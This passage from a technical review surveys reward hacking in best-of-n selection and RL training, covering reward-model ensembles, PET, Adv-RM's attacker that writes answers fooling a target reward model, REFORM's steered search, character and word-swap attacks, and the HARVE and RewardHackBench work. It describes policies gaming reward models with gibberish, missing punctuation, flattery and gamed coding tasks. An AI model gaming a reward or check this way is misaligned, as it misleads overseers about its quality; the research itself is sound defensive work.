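An earlier remedy was to train several reward models and distrust answers they disagree on. In 2023, Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores: averaging them, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of their variance from the average. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 2 and the other two give it −1. The average is 1.4, the lowest is −1, and subtracting half the variance from the average gives 0.6.

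Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules are versions of their cautious reward, described earlier. Averaging and taking the lowest score are its two extremes. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the cautious reward equals the average minus 1/(2b) times the variance, where b is the weight of the KL penalty. They warn that the variance is hard to estimate from a few models. With five models, the typical error is about 71% of the true variance.

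Ensembles reduced reward hacking in these early experiments but didn't eliminate it. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the members can share the same faults. If every reward model learned from similar data that long answers are better, they will all give a long, wrong answer a high score, and the matching scores will look like certainty. Ensembles also multiply the compute needed for training and scoring, which Yu and colleagues consider impractical. Later methods such as PET and caution are designed to provide a similar benefit with a single reward model.

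*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines reward models and language models in an ensemble and sets each model's weight using a small set of verified answers. The tuned ensemble kept improving as the number of samples grew, but its success depends on how correlated its members' errors are.

### Retraining or changing the selection rule

PET changes the reward model's weights, while caution and HedgeTune change how the system uses its scores. Their demands differ.

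| Approach | Extra computation | Data needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with PET | n answers per training prompt and a fine-tuning run, but nothing extra per reply | Labelled preference pairs | Errors that the labelled pairs support, and answers too rare to win during training |
| Caution | A small training run, then extra scoring for every candidate | Prompts and unlabelled answers, plus some known answers to set λ | Wrong answers that look typical |
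| Tuning n or the softness of selection | Scoring one sample of answers, with possible savings afterwards from a smaller n | Known answers or trusted scores | Ranking errors at the chosen setting, and later changes in the policy or the prompts |
| Ensemble | Training and running several reward models | Labelled preference pairs | Errors that the members share |

Tuning n is the easiest option if checkable answers exist, but it can only find the peak of the existing curve of accuracy against n. Retraining and caution both reorder the candidates, so they can also raise the peak. Tuning needs only scores from the reward model, so it works even when a developer can reach the model only through a paid service. Caution needs the model's internal activations, and PET needs its weights.

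PET and caution both lower the scores of unfamiliar answers, but caution measures familiarity against the policy's usual answers and PET measures it against the preference data. In the example about the Moon's phases, if the policy often gives the Earth's shadow as the cause, answer D looks typical and caution barely penalises it. PET would still lower D's score unless the labelled pairs supported it. Answer E, with the ball and the lamp, could lose under either method because it is unlike both the policy's usual answers and the preference data.

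Regularised versions of best-of-n also change how responses are selected. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that regularisation penalties can amount to preparing for the worst reward errors within a set limit. A selection rule is easy to adjust for each task or switch off, whereas retraining the reward model carries both good and bad corrections into every later use. Developers could also combine the two by retraining a reward model and then tuning n for the new one.

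### The missing curve for adversarial training

No published test seems to plot accuracy up to a large n for an adversarially trained reward model, although a little-known one may exist. PET's tests stopped at n = 128 and relied on a judge for summaries. Tests of Adv-RM, which trains on failures found by search, used a simulated true reward instead of known answers.

The robustness test suggested earlier for PET, with its control for extra training, would not take very much computation on GSM8K. Generating 512 answers to each of the 1,319 test questions would give a pool of about 675,000 answers, which every reward model could score. The formula above gives the accuracy at every n up to 512 from that one pool. Yu and colleagues' pairing of policy and reward model would suit the test because its ordinary best-of-n curve clearly falls as n grows. The checking program should record wrong answers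 and formatting errors separately.

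## Reward models trained on failures found by search

PET trains only on the highest-scoring answer in each batch sampled from the base policy, so its training data seldom includes the rare errors that matter at large n. Two other methods from 2025 search for errors. Adv-RM trains a separate policy to write answers that the reward model scores too highly, while REFORM uses the reward model's scores to guide a policy, one word at a time, towards answers that the reward model scores wrongly. Both add these answers to the preference data and train a new reward model with the standard Bradley-Terry loss.

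The hard part is labelling the answers that the search finds. A high score doesn't prove that an answer is bad, and paying people to check each one would be slow and expensive. Each method therefore needs some other evidence that the reward model has made a mistake.

### How Adv-RM trains an attacker

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, start with two reward models. The target, r₁, is the one they want to improve, and r₂ serves as a check on it. An attacker, which begins as an ordinary chat model, learns by reinforcement learning to write answers that r₁ scores high and r₂ scores low. Its reward for answer y to prompt x is

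r₁(x, y) − λ r₂(x, y), if r₁(x, y) > T(x),

r₁(x, y) − 25, otherwise.

The threshold T(x) is the target's average score for the reference policy's answers to the same prompt. Both reward models' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and λ is 8, 10 or 12. (The printed formula subtracts a constant that the appendix sets to −25. That would reward failure, so the sign must be a slip.)

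Some invented scores show why the formula needs both the large λ and the threshold. Here λ = 10 and T(x) = 0.

| Answer | r₁ | r₂ | r₁ − r₂ | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent, and both models rate it highly | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −11 |
| Rambling, and only the target likes it | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2.0 | 15.5 |
| Gibberish, and both models dislike it | −2.0 | −3.0 | 1.0 | −27 |

An attacker that maximised the unweighted difference in scores would write the excellent answer, because the two models score it differently. With λ = 10, the rambling answer earns by far the highest reward. Without the threshold, the gibberish would earn 28, more than either of the others, even though the target already scores it low. Bukharin and colleagues removed these parts one at a time in a simulated test. The full method succeeded on 93% of prompts by their strict standard, compared with 16% when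 the two models had equal weights and 0% without the threshold.

Adv-RM turns the attacks into training data as follows.

1. Collect the answers that the attacker wrote during its training.
2. Keep an answer if the target scores it above T(x) and its value of r₁ − λr₂ is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the reference policy's answers.
3. Pair it with an answer from the reference policy that the target scores above average for that prompt. Label the reference policy's answer as chosen and the attacker's as rejected.
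4. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. Train a new attacker against the new reward model and repeat.

Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds because the attack no longer worked. With λ near 10, their filter mostly tests whether the second reward model, r₂, scores an answer very low, although they describe it as a test of disagreement between the reward models. In practice, Adv-RM relies on r₂'s score to label an answer as bad.

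Their own analysis suggests that disagreement between reward models is a reliable sign of low quality only in extreme cases. Disagreement had almost no correlation with true quality among the reference policy's answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the attacker's answers, where disagreement was much larger. They conclude that disagreement is useful for finding failures but adds noise when subtracted from every answer's score, as some ensemble methods do.

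### How often the attacks succeed

An attack succeeds if the target reward model scores the attacker's answer above an ordinary answer that is actually better. In the simulated test, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a large NVIDIA reward model, provided the true reward, and the targets were smaller reward models trained on its labels. Adv-RM generated four attacks for each of 128 test prompts and kept the most extreme. All 128 succeeded, even by the strict standard, which requires the true reward to be at least 1.96 standard deviations below the average for ordinary answers.

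For comparison, the team trained a policy against the ordinary reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best result. The policy's answers succeeded as attacks on only 8% of test prompts, or 1% by the strict standard. Most were still good answers with quirks such as too much formatting. The answers that Adv-RM adds to the training data are therefore much stranger than those that ordinary reward hacking produces, at least at this stage of training.

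Bukharin and colleagues attacked three public reward models that scored near the top of RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs for testing reward models. They used human raters and two language models as judges.

| Target | Human raters | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

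The four raters didn't know which method had produced each pair. They judged only about 50 pairs per target, so the lower two human figures have standard errors of 5 to 6 points, and even 50 successes out of 50 would be consistent with a true rate as low as about 94%. The attacks still did far better than the alternatives. Replacing words with synonyms, a standard way to attack text classifiers, succeeded 13% to 20% of the time according to the same raters.

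Llama 405B judged 24% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B successful, while people found that most of them worked. A developer who relied on Llama 405B alone would have concluded that Llama-Nemotron 70B was fairly safe. Part of the gap may come from the scoring rule, which counted a success only if Llama 405B preferred the ordinary answer in both orders. The two models also belong to the same family and may make the same mistakes.

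Each target had a different weakness. Skywork 27B gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron 70B to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron model didn't work on the other, although a few transferred to Skywork 27B. A list of one reward model's failures would therefore do little to help repair another.

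### What retraining improved

The team ran the retraining experiments on reward models with 8 billion parameters instead of the large public ones, and tested them by training policies against them with reinforcement learning. In the simulated setting, true reward reached about the same peak as with an ordinary reward model, or slightly higher, and then barely declined. With real preference data, policies stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many training steps as with an ordinary reward model. Policies trained against an ordinary reward model did best after about 50 steps in the simulated setting and 80 with real preference data.

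This is direct evidence of robustness to reward hacking, which the PET experiments don't provide. It also distinguishes robustness from ranking ability, because the best policy trained with Adv-RM was only slightly better than the best from ordinary training. A developer who could measure true quality and stop training at the right step would gain little from Adv-RM. Most developers can't measure quality that well, so being able to train safely for longer is still valuable.

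RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. It rose from 61.2% to 64.0% on the harder chat questions but fell from 97.2% to 96.1% on the easier ones. Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench scores to choose which training checkpoint to keep, so these figures are not an independent test. It is safest to conclude only that the added pairs did not make the reward model worse overall.

*RRM* (Liu et al., 2025) takes less compute than Adv-RM because it requires no attacker. It adds training pairs that compare an answer to the prompt with answers to other prompts. On a 9-billion-parameter reward model, this raised RewardBench accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%. Bukharin and colleagues found that RRM came close to Adv-RM in policy tests, though policy training was less stable. Developers could use both methods, since RRM adds random mismatches and Adv-RM adds targeted failures.

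Adv-RM took 672 GPU-hours, including training the final policy, which is three times the 224 for ordinary training. The difference comes from two extra rounds, each of which took 192 hours to train the attacker and 32 to train the new reward model. The total includes no time for training r₂, so it assumes that this second reward model is already available. A developer who wants a reward model only for best-of-n, and has no policy to train, would need 480 hours instead of 32, or 15 times as many.

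Best-of-n might also benefit less than reinforcement learning. It can return only what the base policy writes, and ordinary policies rarely leave out all punctuation or insert gibberish. If the base policy wrote such an answer once in a million draws, it would appear in only 0.05% of batches of 512. Reinforcement learning can make the same answer common by rewarding it repeatedly. Bukharin and colleagues didn't test best-of-n, so it is unknown whether training a reward model on these strange failures also corrects the milder ones that score highest in ordinary batches.

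### Why more failures made the result worse

Policies did best when the training data included about 1,000 of the attacker's pairs, and adding more made the policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the attacks are not very diverse. Reinforcement learning tends to settle on whatever trick earns the most reward, such as leaving out punctuation, and the reward model learns little from more examples of the same trick after the first few hundred.

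Adv-RM's pairs may add to the problem because the reference policy wrote every chosen answer and the attacker wrote every rejected one. A reward model can therefore lower its loss by learning to recognise the reference policy's style, without learning anything about quality. With 1,000 of these pairs, the human comparisons probably limit how much the reward model relies on this shortcut. With many more, it might start to penalise any answer in a different style, including good ones.

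*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses an attacker without retraining the reward model. It trains a second network, the Auditor, to recognise exploitative answers from the reward model's internal activations. During policy training, the Auditor controls whether an answer earns its reward. This reduced flattery, excessive length and the gaming of coding tasks, with no loss in general performance. Like caution, the Auditor uses the reward model's activations, but it learns from examples of actual exploits.

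### Errors that both reward models share

Adv-RM's search moves away from errors that r₁ and r₂ both make, so it can't find them. In the example about the Moon's phases, the reward model gives the wrong but confident answer D a score of 1.9. If r₂ also overrates tidy, confident text and gives D 1.7, the attacker's reward for D is 1.9 − 10 × 1.7, or about −15, so the attacker learns to avoid answers like D.

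Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models agree on answers picked by best-of-n. At each model size, they pretrained five copies of the language model T5 with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. The 25 reward models at each size were about equally accurate on held-out pairs. The team then used one reward model to pick answers by best-of-n and scored those answers with the others.

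Reward models from a different pretraining run scored the picks clearly lower than reward models from the same run did. Larger models showed the same gap. Two reward models from different runs chose different answers from the same batch of 16 more than half the time. Many of a reward model's errors evidently come from pretraining, before it sees any preference data.

In Adv-RM's simulated test, r₁ and r₂ came from the same pretrained model and the same data, and differed only in the order of the training examples. Given Eisenstein and colleagues' results, such a pair should share more errors than two separately pretrained models. The pair disagreed often enough for the attacker to find a failure on every prompt, but this 100% success rate doesn't measure how many failures went unnoticed. The attack on Skywork 27B used a better pairing, because the target was built on Google's Gemma and the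 second model on Meta's Llama.

Separate pretraining doesn't remove every shared error either. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against all five runs combined, summaries still became too wordy and chat answers fell into stock formats. One hopeful sign for Adv-RM is that the policies in its simulated test showed little of the usual growth in length. Perhaps learning from strange failures also weakens some of the shared biases, but Bukharin and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

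### How REFORM steers a policy towards errors

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, use no second reward model and train no attacker. Their method, REFORM, needs one policy that writes good answers and another that writes bad ones. In their experiments, which used preference data about helpfulness and safety, this mostly meant harmless answers and harmful ones. REFORM then searches for

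- the lowest-scoring answers that the good policy would write, and
- the highest-scoring answers that the bad policy would write.

The first search finds answers that the reward model underrates, which PET and Adv-RM don't search for. Underrating matters in best-of-n because a good candidate loses if its score is too low, even when the reward model doesn't overrate any of the others.

REFORM builds each answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the reward model scores the text so far with each of the policy's five most likely next tokens added. REFORM combines these scores with the policy's probabilities and samples a token, favouring low scores when the good policy is generating the answer and high scores when the bad policy is. Restricting the choice to five tokens keeps the text fairly readable. With ten or more, the search found more overrated bad answers, but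 they were harder to read. One weakness is that the reward model was trained on complete answers but has to score unfinished ones here.

Two of the published examples found by search come from prompts that ask for help with a crime. In one, the reward model scored a garbled refusal at −1.2 and the two answers in the dataset, which both explained how to carry out the crime, at 3.3 and 2.1. In the other, it scored a misspelled harmful answer at 6.0, above the 3.4 it gave the answer labellers had chosen.

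Pathmanathan and Huang search only from the training pairs with the lowest Bradley-Terry loss, where the reward model already scores the chosen answer furthest above the rejected one. They regard these pairs as the most influential, presumably because the examples reflect the patterns that the reward model has learned best. The failures they add amount to about 5% of the training data.

They then train a new reward model from scratch on the enlarged dataset. On BeaverTails, a dataset of answers to mostly harmful requests, accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell slightly, from 68.8% to 67.0%. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, it fell from 63.3% to 62.7%. Fine-tuning the existing reward model on only the new examples takes less compute, but it reduced accuracy on BeaverTails to 51.5%, barely better than chance. A penalty that kept the model's activations close to their old values raised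 this only to 52.3%. PET also fine-tunes an existing reward model, but it includes the original labelled pairs in every step, which probably prevents a similar drop in accuracy.

### Edited answers and a score that overshoots

To test robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang edited the preferred answers in the test set and measured how much accuracy fell. The four kinds of edit included padding the text, repeating harmful words and putting them in capitals. On average, the REFORM reward model lost less accuracy than the original, though it did slightly worse on capitals. A later version of the work, *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026), added a second, 14-billion-parameter model and reported an average improvement of 35% to 45%. If this means that accuracy fell by 35% to 45% less, an edit that lowered the original reward model's accuracy by 20% would lower the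 new one's by 11% to 13%.

This measure is seriously flawed because it checks only whether the edited answer still scores above the rejected one. A reward model therefore passes even if the edit raises the score a great deal, as happens in one of the published examples.

| Version of one preferred answer | Original reward model | REFORM |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| With harmful words repeated | −8.4 | 8.8 |

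A robust reward model would give both versions about the same score. The original model scores the repetitive version nearly 12 points lower, and REFORM's model scores it more than 5 points higher. The test counts the second result as a success, but in best-of-n a model like this would choose the repetitive answer over the clean one, so REFORM may have replaced one error with its opposite. A single example can't show how common this is, but the average absolute change in score would, and it can be calculated from data the experiment already produced.

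Pathmanathan and Huang anticipate part of this objection. They argue that a reward model that doesn't penalize odd text does no harm as long as the base policy doesn't write any, because best-of-n only chooses among the base policy's answers. This is true of a strong policy, but theirs sometimes did write odd text. The sample best-of-n answer they print starts by declining a request to spread mistrust online, then turns into a misspelled passage about impostor syndrome.

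### REFORM in best-of-n and policy training

REFORM is one of the few methods of this kind with a reported best-of-n test. The base policy generated 16 answers to each BeaverTails prompt, and either the original reward model or REFORM's version selected one. Google's Gemini rated the selected answer from 1 (complete refusal) to 5 (full compliance with the harmful request). The answers selected by REFORM's version were slightly less harmful and about equally readable, as measured by how predictable the text was under GPT-2, a small language model.

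So the added training did not damage selection at n = 16, and may have helped a little. The test provides little evidence about reward hacking because it included no larger n. The rating also covers only one part of quality, so a reward model that always picked the bluntest refusal would get a nearly perfect score, and the rambling sample answer would also score well.

Pathmanathan and Huang also trained policies with PPO and DPO. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, used the reward model's scores directly. DPO trains on preference pairs without reinforcement learning, so they sampled two answers to each prompt and used the reward model to label one as preferred. In both cases, policies trained with REFORM were somewhat less harmful than those trained with the original reward model and about as readable. With PPO, their answers were slightly more varied in wording but slightly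 less varied in meaning. With DPO, they were slightly less varied in both. Best-of-n gave slightly less harmful answers than either PPO or DPO, which surprised the team.

Some of this gain may come from correcting the original reward model's very low scores for harmless text on alarming subjects. Retraining raised the score of a factual description of crack cocaine from −19.6 to 6.1, and that of a refusal to help falsify public records from −11.8 to 5.7. It also raised the score of instructions for robbing a gas station, but only from −13.4 to −4.8. The team picked these examples by hand, but they fit the purpose of the first search, which is to find good answers with undeserved low scores.

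### How each method decides that an answer is bad

The methods differ most in where their labels come from. PET treats every best-of-n pick as suspect, Adv-RM relies on a second reward model, and REFORM relies on the policy that wrote the answer. For problems with worked solutions, an automatic check can supply the labels. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses such a check to label each step of a solution, and trains reward models to judge the steps.

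| Method | Evidence that an answer is bad | When the label is wrong | What the search misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET | It won the batch | The winner is excellent but unlike the labelled data | Answers too rare to win during training |
| Adv-RM | The second reward model scores it very low | The second model underrates a good answer | Errors that both reward models make |
| REFORM | A policy that writes bad answers produced it | The steering makes the policy write a good answer | Failures that neither policy is likely to write |
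| Step checking | It differs from a worked solution | The step is valid but unusual | Any task without a worked solution |

The three methods treat Answer E in the Moon example, the excellent explanation with a ball and a lamp, differently. PET lowers its score, but Adv-RM would leave it alone if the second reward model gave it a high score. REFORM would treat it as good if the good policy had written it, and would add it to the data only if the reward model scored it too low.

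The accuracy of REFORM's labels depends on how well its two policies separate good responses from bad ones. When the policies differ mainly in harmfulness, the method labels even a garbled refusal as good. One published example is a long, confused refusal to suggest a shampoo-bottle prank. Labellers had preferred an answer that suggested glitter, and many people would rank that answer above the refusal. Training on such examples could teach a reward model to reward caution over usefulness, and a test that rates only harmfulness would not detect this.

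Wrong labels do more damage in some methods than in others. PET stops lowering a pick's score once another candidate overtakes it, whereas the preference pairs in Adv-RM and REFORM keep pushing until the chosen answer has a clear lead. The extra push helps when the rejected answer is overrated, like D. But if the second reward model wrongly scored E very low, Adv-RM would push E's score well below that of an ordinary answer. Adv-RM therefore needs accurate labels more than PET does. Judging by the human ratings, between 79% and 100% of its labels would be right on the large public models, which compares well with the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers.

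Juneja and colleagues check steps with software rather than a model's judgment. A generator rewrites a correct step of a mathematical solution, and the software compares the new step with the original by wording, numbers and order of operations. The generator gains a point if the new step is wrong but the reward model accepts it, gains nothing if the reward model catches the error, and loses a point if the step is still correct. Half of the steps used to train the reward model are correct, and the other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the reward model keeps detecting the kinds of errors that earlier versions produced.

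The team then used the reward model to guide four other language models, with up to five attempts at each step, which is a small best-of-n selection within each solution. They report that accuracy was on average 3.4 points higher than with the strongest comparable reward model, but the printed scores for the five mathematics benchmarks give an average lead of about 2.3 points when each benchmark counts equally. The gains were largest on problems unlike those in training. Comparing steps with a worked solution can still mark an unfamiliar but valid step as an error, and no such solution exists for most of the open-ended requests that reward models have to judge.

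## Attacks unlike those used in training

Adv-RM's developers stopped training once their own attacker could no longer find successful attacks, but a different attacker might still have found some. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained reward models against several kinds of text change, separately and in combination. They then attacked each model with the kinds of change it had trained on and with kinds it hadn't.

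### The attacks and the training

Three of the attacks start from an answer that the reward model correctly scores below a better one, and edit the worse answer until it scores higher.

- Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
- Gradient-guided swaps replace tokens, using the reward model's gradients to predict which replacements will raise the score. The attacker needs the model's weights.
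- Language-model swaps replace words with alternatives that a small language model considers plausible in context. The results are often readable.

A fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into the better answer, and succeeds if the score rises at all.

To train against simple edits, gradient-guided swaps or inserted sentences, Tamber and colleagues make one change to each answer in a batch and add a penalty to the usual loss:

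w · max(0, r(x, changed answer) − r(x, original answer))².

If deleting a word raises an answer's score from 1.0 to 1.5, the penalty is 0.25w. If the score falls or stays the same, the penalty is zero. Using the method doesn't require knowing whether the original answer was good. It only requires assuming that the change didn't improve the answer, which is usually safe for a random typo.

They tried two other kinds of training. One slightly shifts the numbers that represent each token inside the model, in the direction that most increases the training loss. The other penalises any difference in score between an answer and its paraphrase. Their combined method uses everything except paraphrases, which had helped little. None of the methods used language-model swaps in training, so this attack is the clearest test of whether resistance carries over to attacks unlike those used in training.

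### How far resistance carried over

The reward models had 3 billion parameters. The test used 100 prompts, each with one good answer and three worse ones, so each swapping or editing attack had 300 attempts. The table gives attack success rates at medium training strength.

| Trained against | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
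| Nothing (ordinary training) | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Internal shifts | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Some resistance carried over to attacks not used in training. Training against gradient-guided swaps cut the success of simple edits by about 20 points, and training against inserted sentences cut it by 8. Combined training lowered the success of both simple edits and gradient-guided swaps by about 31 points, but lowered the success of language-model swaps by only 2.3. Accuracy on ordinary preference tests barely changed, at 62.9% compared with 63.3%.

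Stronger training gave more protection against attacks not used in training. At the highest strength, training against gradient-guided swaps alone reduced the success of language-model swaps to 89.7% and of simple edits to 30.3%. It protected better than medium-strength combined training against all three swapping and editing attacks, and the resulting model had an accuracy of 62.8%. However, training with the strongest internal shifts raised the success of inserted sentences from 2.33% to 4.01%.

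A reward model can also resist some of these attacks without adversarial training. Tamber and colleagues attacked a 3-billion-parameter Skywork model trained on 26 million preference pairs. Simple edits succeeded 57.3% of the time and language-model swaps 89.7%, both less often than against the combined model. The attacks succeeded more often against the 8-billion-parameter version, at 84.0% and 93.7%, so neither more data nor a larger model reliably solves the problem.

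### Search budgets and steps to success

These success rates are high partly because the attacker tries so many candidates. At each step it keeps 16 versions of the answer and tries 16 changes to each, for up to 512 steps, so it can score up to about 131,000 texts per answer.

A smaller search can make a model look much safer than it is. Tamber and colleagues tested this on a search-engine model. Simple edits succeeded 72% of the time against the ordinary version and 9% against one with strong adversarial training. The full search, which tried 64 candidates per step for up to 128 steps, raised those rates to nearly 100% and 78%.

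When almost every attack succeeds eventually, the number of steps an attack takes is a better measure of resistance than the success rate. For language-model swaps, combined training raised the average from 49 steps to 83. This average counts each failed attack as 512 steps, so it depends on both how often attacks succeed and how long they take. The following estimates exclude failed attacks.

| Attack | Steps, ordinary training | Steps, combined training |
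|---|---|---|
| Simple edits | 68 | 135 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73 | 141 |
| Language-model swaps | 46 | 70 |

Combined training offered some protection against language-model swaps, in that successful attacks took about 50% more steps, though the difference is barely visible in the success rate alone.

### When an edited answer is no longer worse

An edited answer may actually be better after dozens of word changes. In one published example, the worse answer explains how to build a generator of racial slurs, and the attacker edits only its later steps. After 195 language-model swaps, the text ends with a warning that generating racist content is illegal and can't be allowed. Most of the harmful guide remains, but the warning justifies some of the increase in score.

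Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that some single language-model swaps may suit the context, so a slightly higher score would not be an error. The search makes this worse because it looks for any change that raises the score, including real improvements. Nobody judged the edited answers again, so it is unclear how many of the successful attacks reflect real errors by the reward model. Human ratings of a few hundred edited answers, like the ratings Adv-RM's developers collected, would help settle this.

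### Why paraphrases helped in another test

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion about paraphrases. They applied 28 kinds of change to the answer pairs in RewardBench, including typos, extra quotation marks and a different layout for mathematical answers. Most of these changes should not affect which answer is better. They then trained a reward model to give each answer and its paraphrase similar scores, and measured how much its accuracy fell under the changes other than paraphrasing.

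| Type of prompt | Fall in accuracy, ordinary training | Fall in accuracy, paraphrase training |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 15.9 points | 8.3 points |
| Harder chat | 17.1 points | 8.9 points |
| Safety | 9.1 points | 5.8 points |
| Coding and mathematics | 21.9 points | 16.6 points |

The added resistance came with a drop in accuracy of 2 to 6 points on unchanged pairs. On safety prompts, the new model was less accurate than the ordinary one even on changed pairs.

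The results probably differ from Tamber and colleagues' because Wu and colleagues didn't search for changes that would fool a particular model. Suppose one edit in 100 fools a reward model, and training reduces this to one in 200. A test with random edits would then find half as many failures. But an attacker that tries 256 edits would still have a 72% chance of finding at least one that works, down from 92%. The two teams also used different training data, loss functions and penalty strengths, any of which could have contributed to the difference.

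Best-of-n is closer to the random test, because the policy writes its candidates without seeing their scores. Wu and colleagues tried it at n = 64, and also fine-tuned a policy on best-of-64 picks. Llama 3 70B, used as the judge, chose the results from the paraphrase-trained reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. The best-of-64 picks still won 57% to 58% of the time when the two answers differed in length by at most three tokens. Those figures come from only 100 to 250 comparisons each, so their standard errors are about 3 to 5 percentage points. The test stopped at n = 64, so it can't show whether quality would fall at larger n.

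### A large change in attacks, a small change in policies

Tamber and colleagues also trained policies by reinforcement learning, using reward models trained with and without combined adversarial training. The policies and reward models in this experiment had 8 billion parameters. Google's Gemini 3 Flash compared the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts, with each pair of answers presented in both orders.

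The table shows how policies trained with the adversarially trained reward models did against policies trained with the ordinary one. The KL coefficient, β, is the weight of the KL penalty.

| Adversarial training strength | KL coefficient | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| Medium | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| High | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
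| High | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% |

The win rate in the top row is 51.9% if a tie counts as half a win. That is less than 2 points above an even split, although the method cut the success of two kinds of attack by about 31 points. The comparison is loose, because the attack results come from the 3-billion-parameter reward models, and Tamber and colleagues report none for the larger adversarially trained ones. Still, the gap is wide enough to show that attack resistance is a poor guide to how much a policy will improve.

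The gain is probably real, since all four comparisons favour adversarial training and the differences in the judge's graded scores are statistically significant. Better ranking may explain part of it, because medium-strength training raised the larger reward model's accuracy from 66.9% to 67.8%. High-strength training raised accuracy only to 67.1% but helped the policies about as much, which suggests resistance to errors also contributed.

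Policies trained with the more resistant reward models also drifted less from the reference policy. Tamber and colleagues interpret this as a sign of reduced reward hacking, but a weaker training signal from the reward model could also reduce drift. They judged only the finished policies, so their results don't show whether quality ever fell during training with the ordinary reward model.

### Errors that look like ordinary answers

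Fluent answers with serious mistakes may be a bigger problem for best-of-n than typos and strange word swaps, because ordinary policies routinely write such answers. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a test of these errors with 1,203 pairs of good and flawed answers covering 13 patterns of error.

Of these pairs, 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Two lawyers drafted or revised the questions and good answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each good answer to add one flaw while keeping its length and structure. Law students then reviewed the pairs. The flaws include invented court cases, missing parts of a legal test, and conclusions with words such as "likely" removed. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark and include answers to the wrong question and polished answers with factual errors.

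Eight public reward models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of the test pairs on average, but their weaknesses varied widely. Six always preferred the good answer when the flawed one reversed the burden of proof. When the flawed answer omitted part of a legal test, no model preferred the good answer more than 79% of the time. One 3-billion-parameter model preferred the good answer only 21% of the time when the flawed one left out caveats.

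### Removing a direction from the reward head

The same team's remedy, HARVE, edits a reward model without training it. The reward model turns each prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h(x, y), and its last layer, the reward head, multiplies them by a list of weights w and adds up the results:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y).

HARVE then proceeds in four steps.

1. Choose the three or four legal patterns on which the reward model does worst.
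2. For each pattern, find the training pairs in which the flawed answer scores higher.
3. Average the difference in h between the flawed and good answers in those pairs. This gives a direction associated with the error.
4. Subtract from w some multiple α of the part that lies along these directions.

At α = 1, the reward head ignores the directions. All eight edits used an α between 1.1 and 2.5, which makes the reward head penalise what it used to reward. If invented citations had raised the score by 2 points on average in the pairs that fooled the model, α = 1 would remove that advantage, α = 1.25 would turn it into a 0.5-point penalty, and α = 2.5 would turn it into a 3-point penalty. An edit this strong might also penalise genuine citations. RewardHackBench might not reveal this, because its invented-case pairs always put the invented citation in the worse answer.

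Liu, Bo and colleagues report that HARVE beat fine-tuning on the chosen patterns for all eight reward models. The averages below, calculated from their published scores, are the share of pairs in which the reward model preferred the better answer. RM-Bench is a separate benchmark covering chat, code, mathematics and safety.

| Version | Chosen patterns | Other patterns | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
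| Original | 62.3% | 79.9% | 56.4% |
| Fine-tuned, 3 general pairs per benchmark pair | 68.0% | 80.7% | 56.6% |
| Fine-tuned, 5 general pairs per benchmark pair | 69.6% | 82.1% | 57.0% |
| HARVE | 86.2% | 80.9% | 61.7% |

HARVE gained about 24 points on the patterns it targeted but only 1 point on the others, where the better fine-tuned version gained more. The paper says performance on the other patterns improved for all eight models, but the printed scores fell for three of them. The RM-Bench gain looks like better evidence of transfer, but the team used RM-Bench results when choosing α, and one model's 21-point gain accounts for about half of the average improvement.

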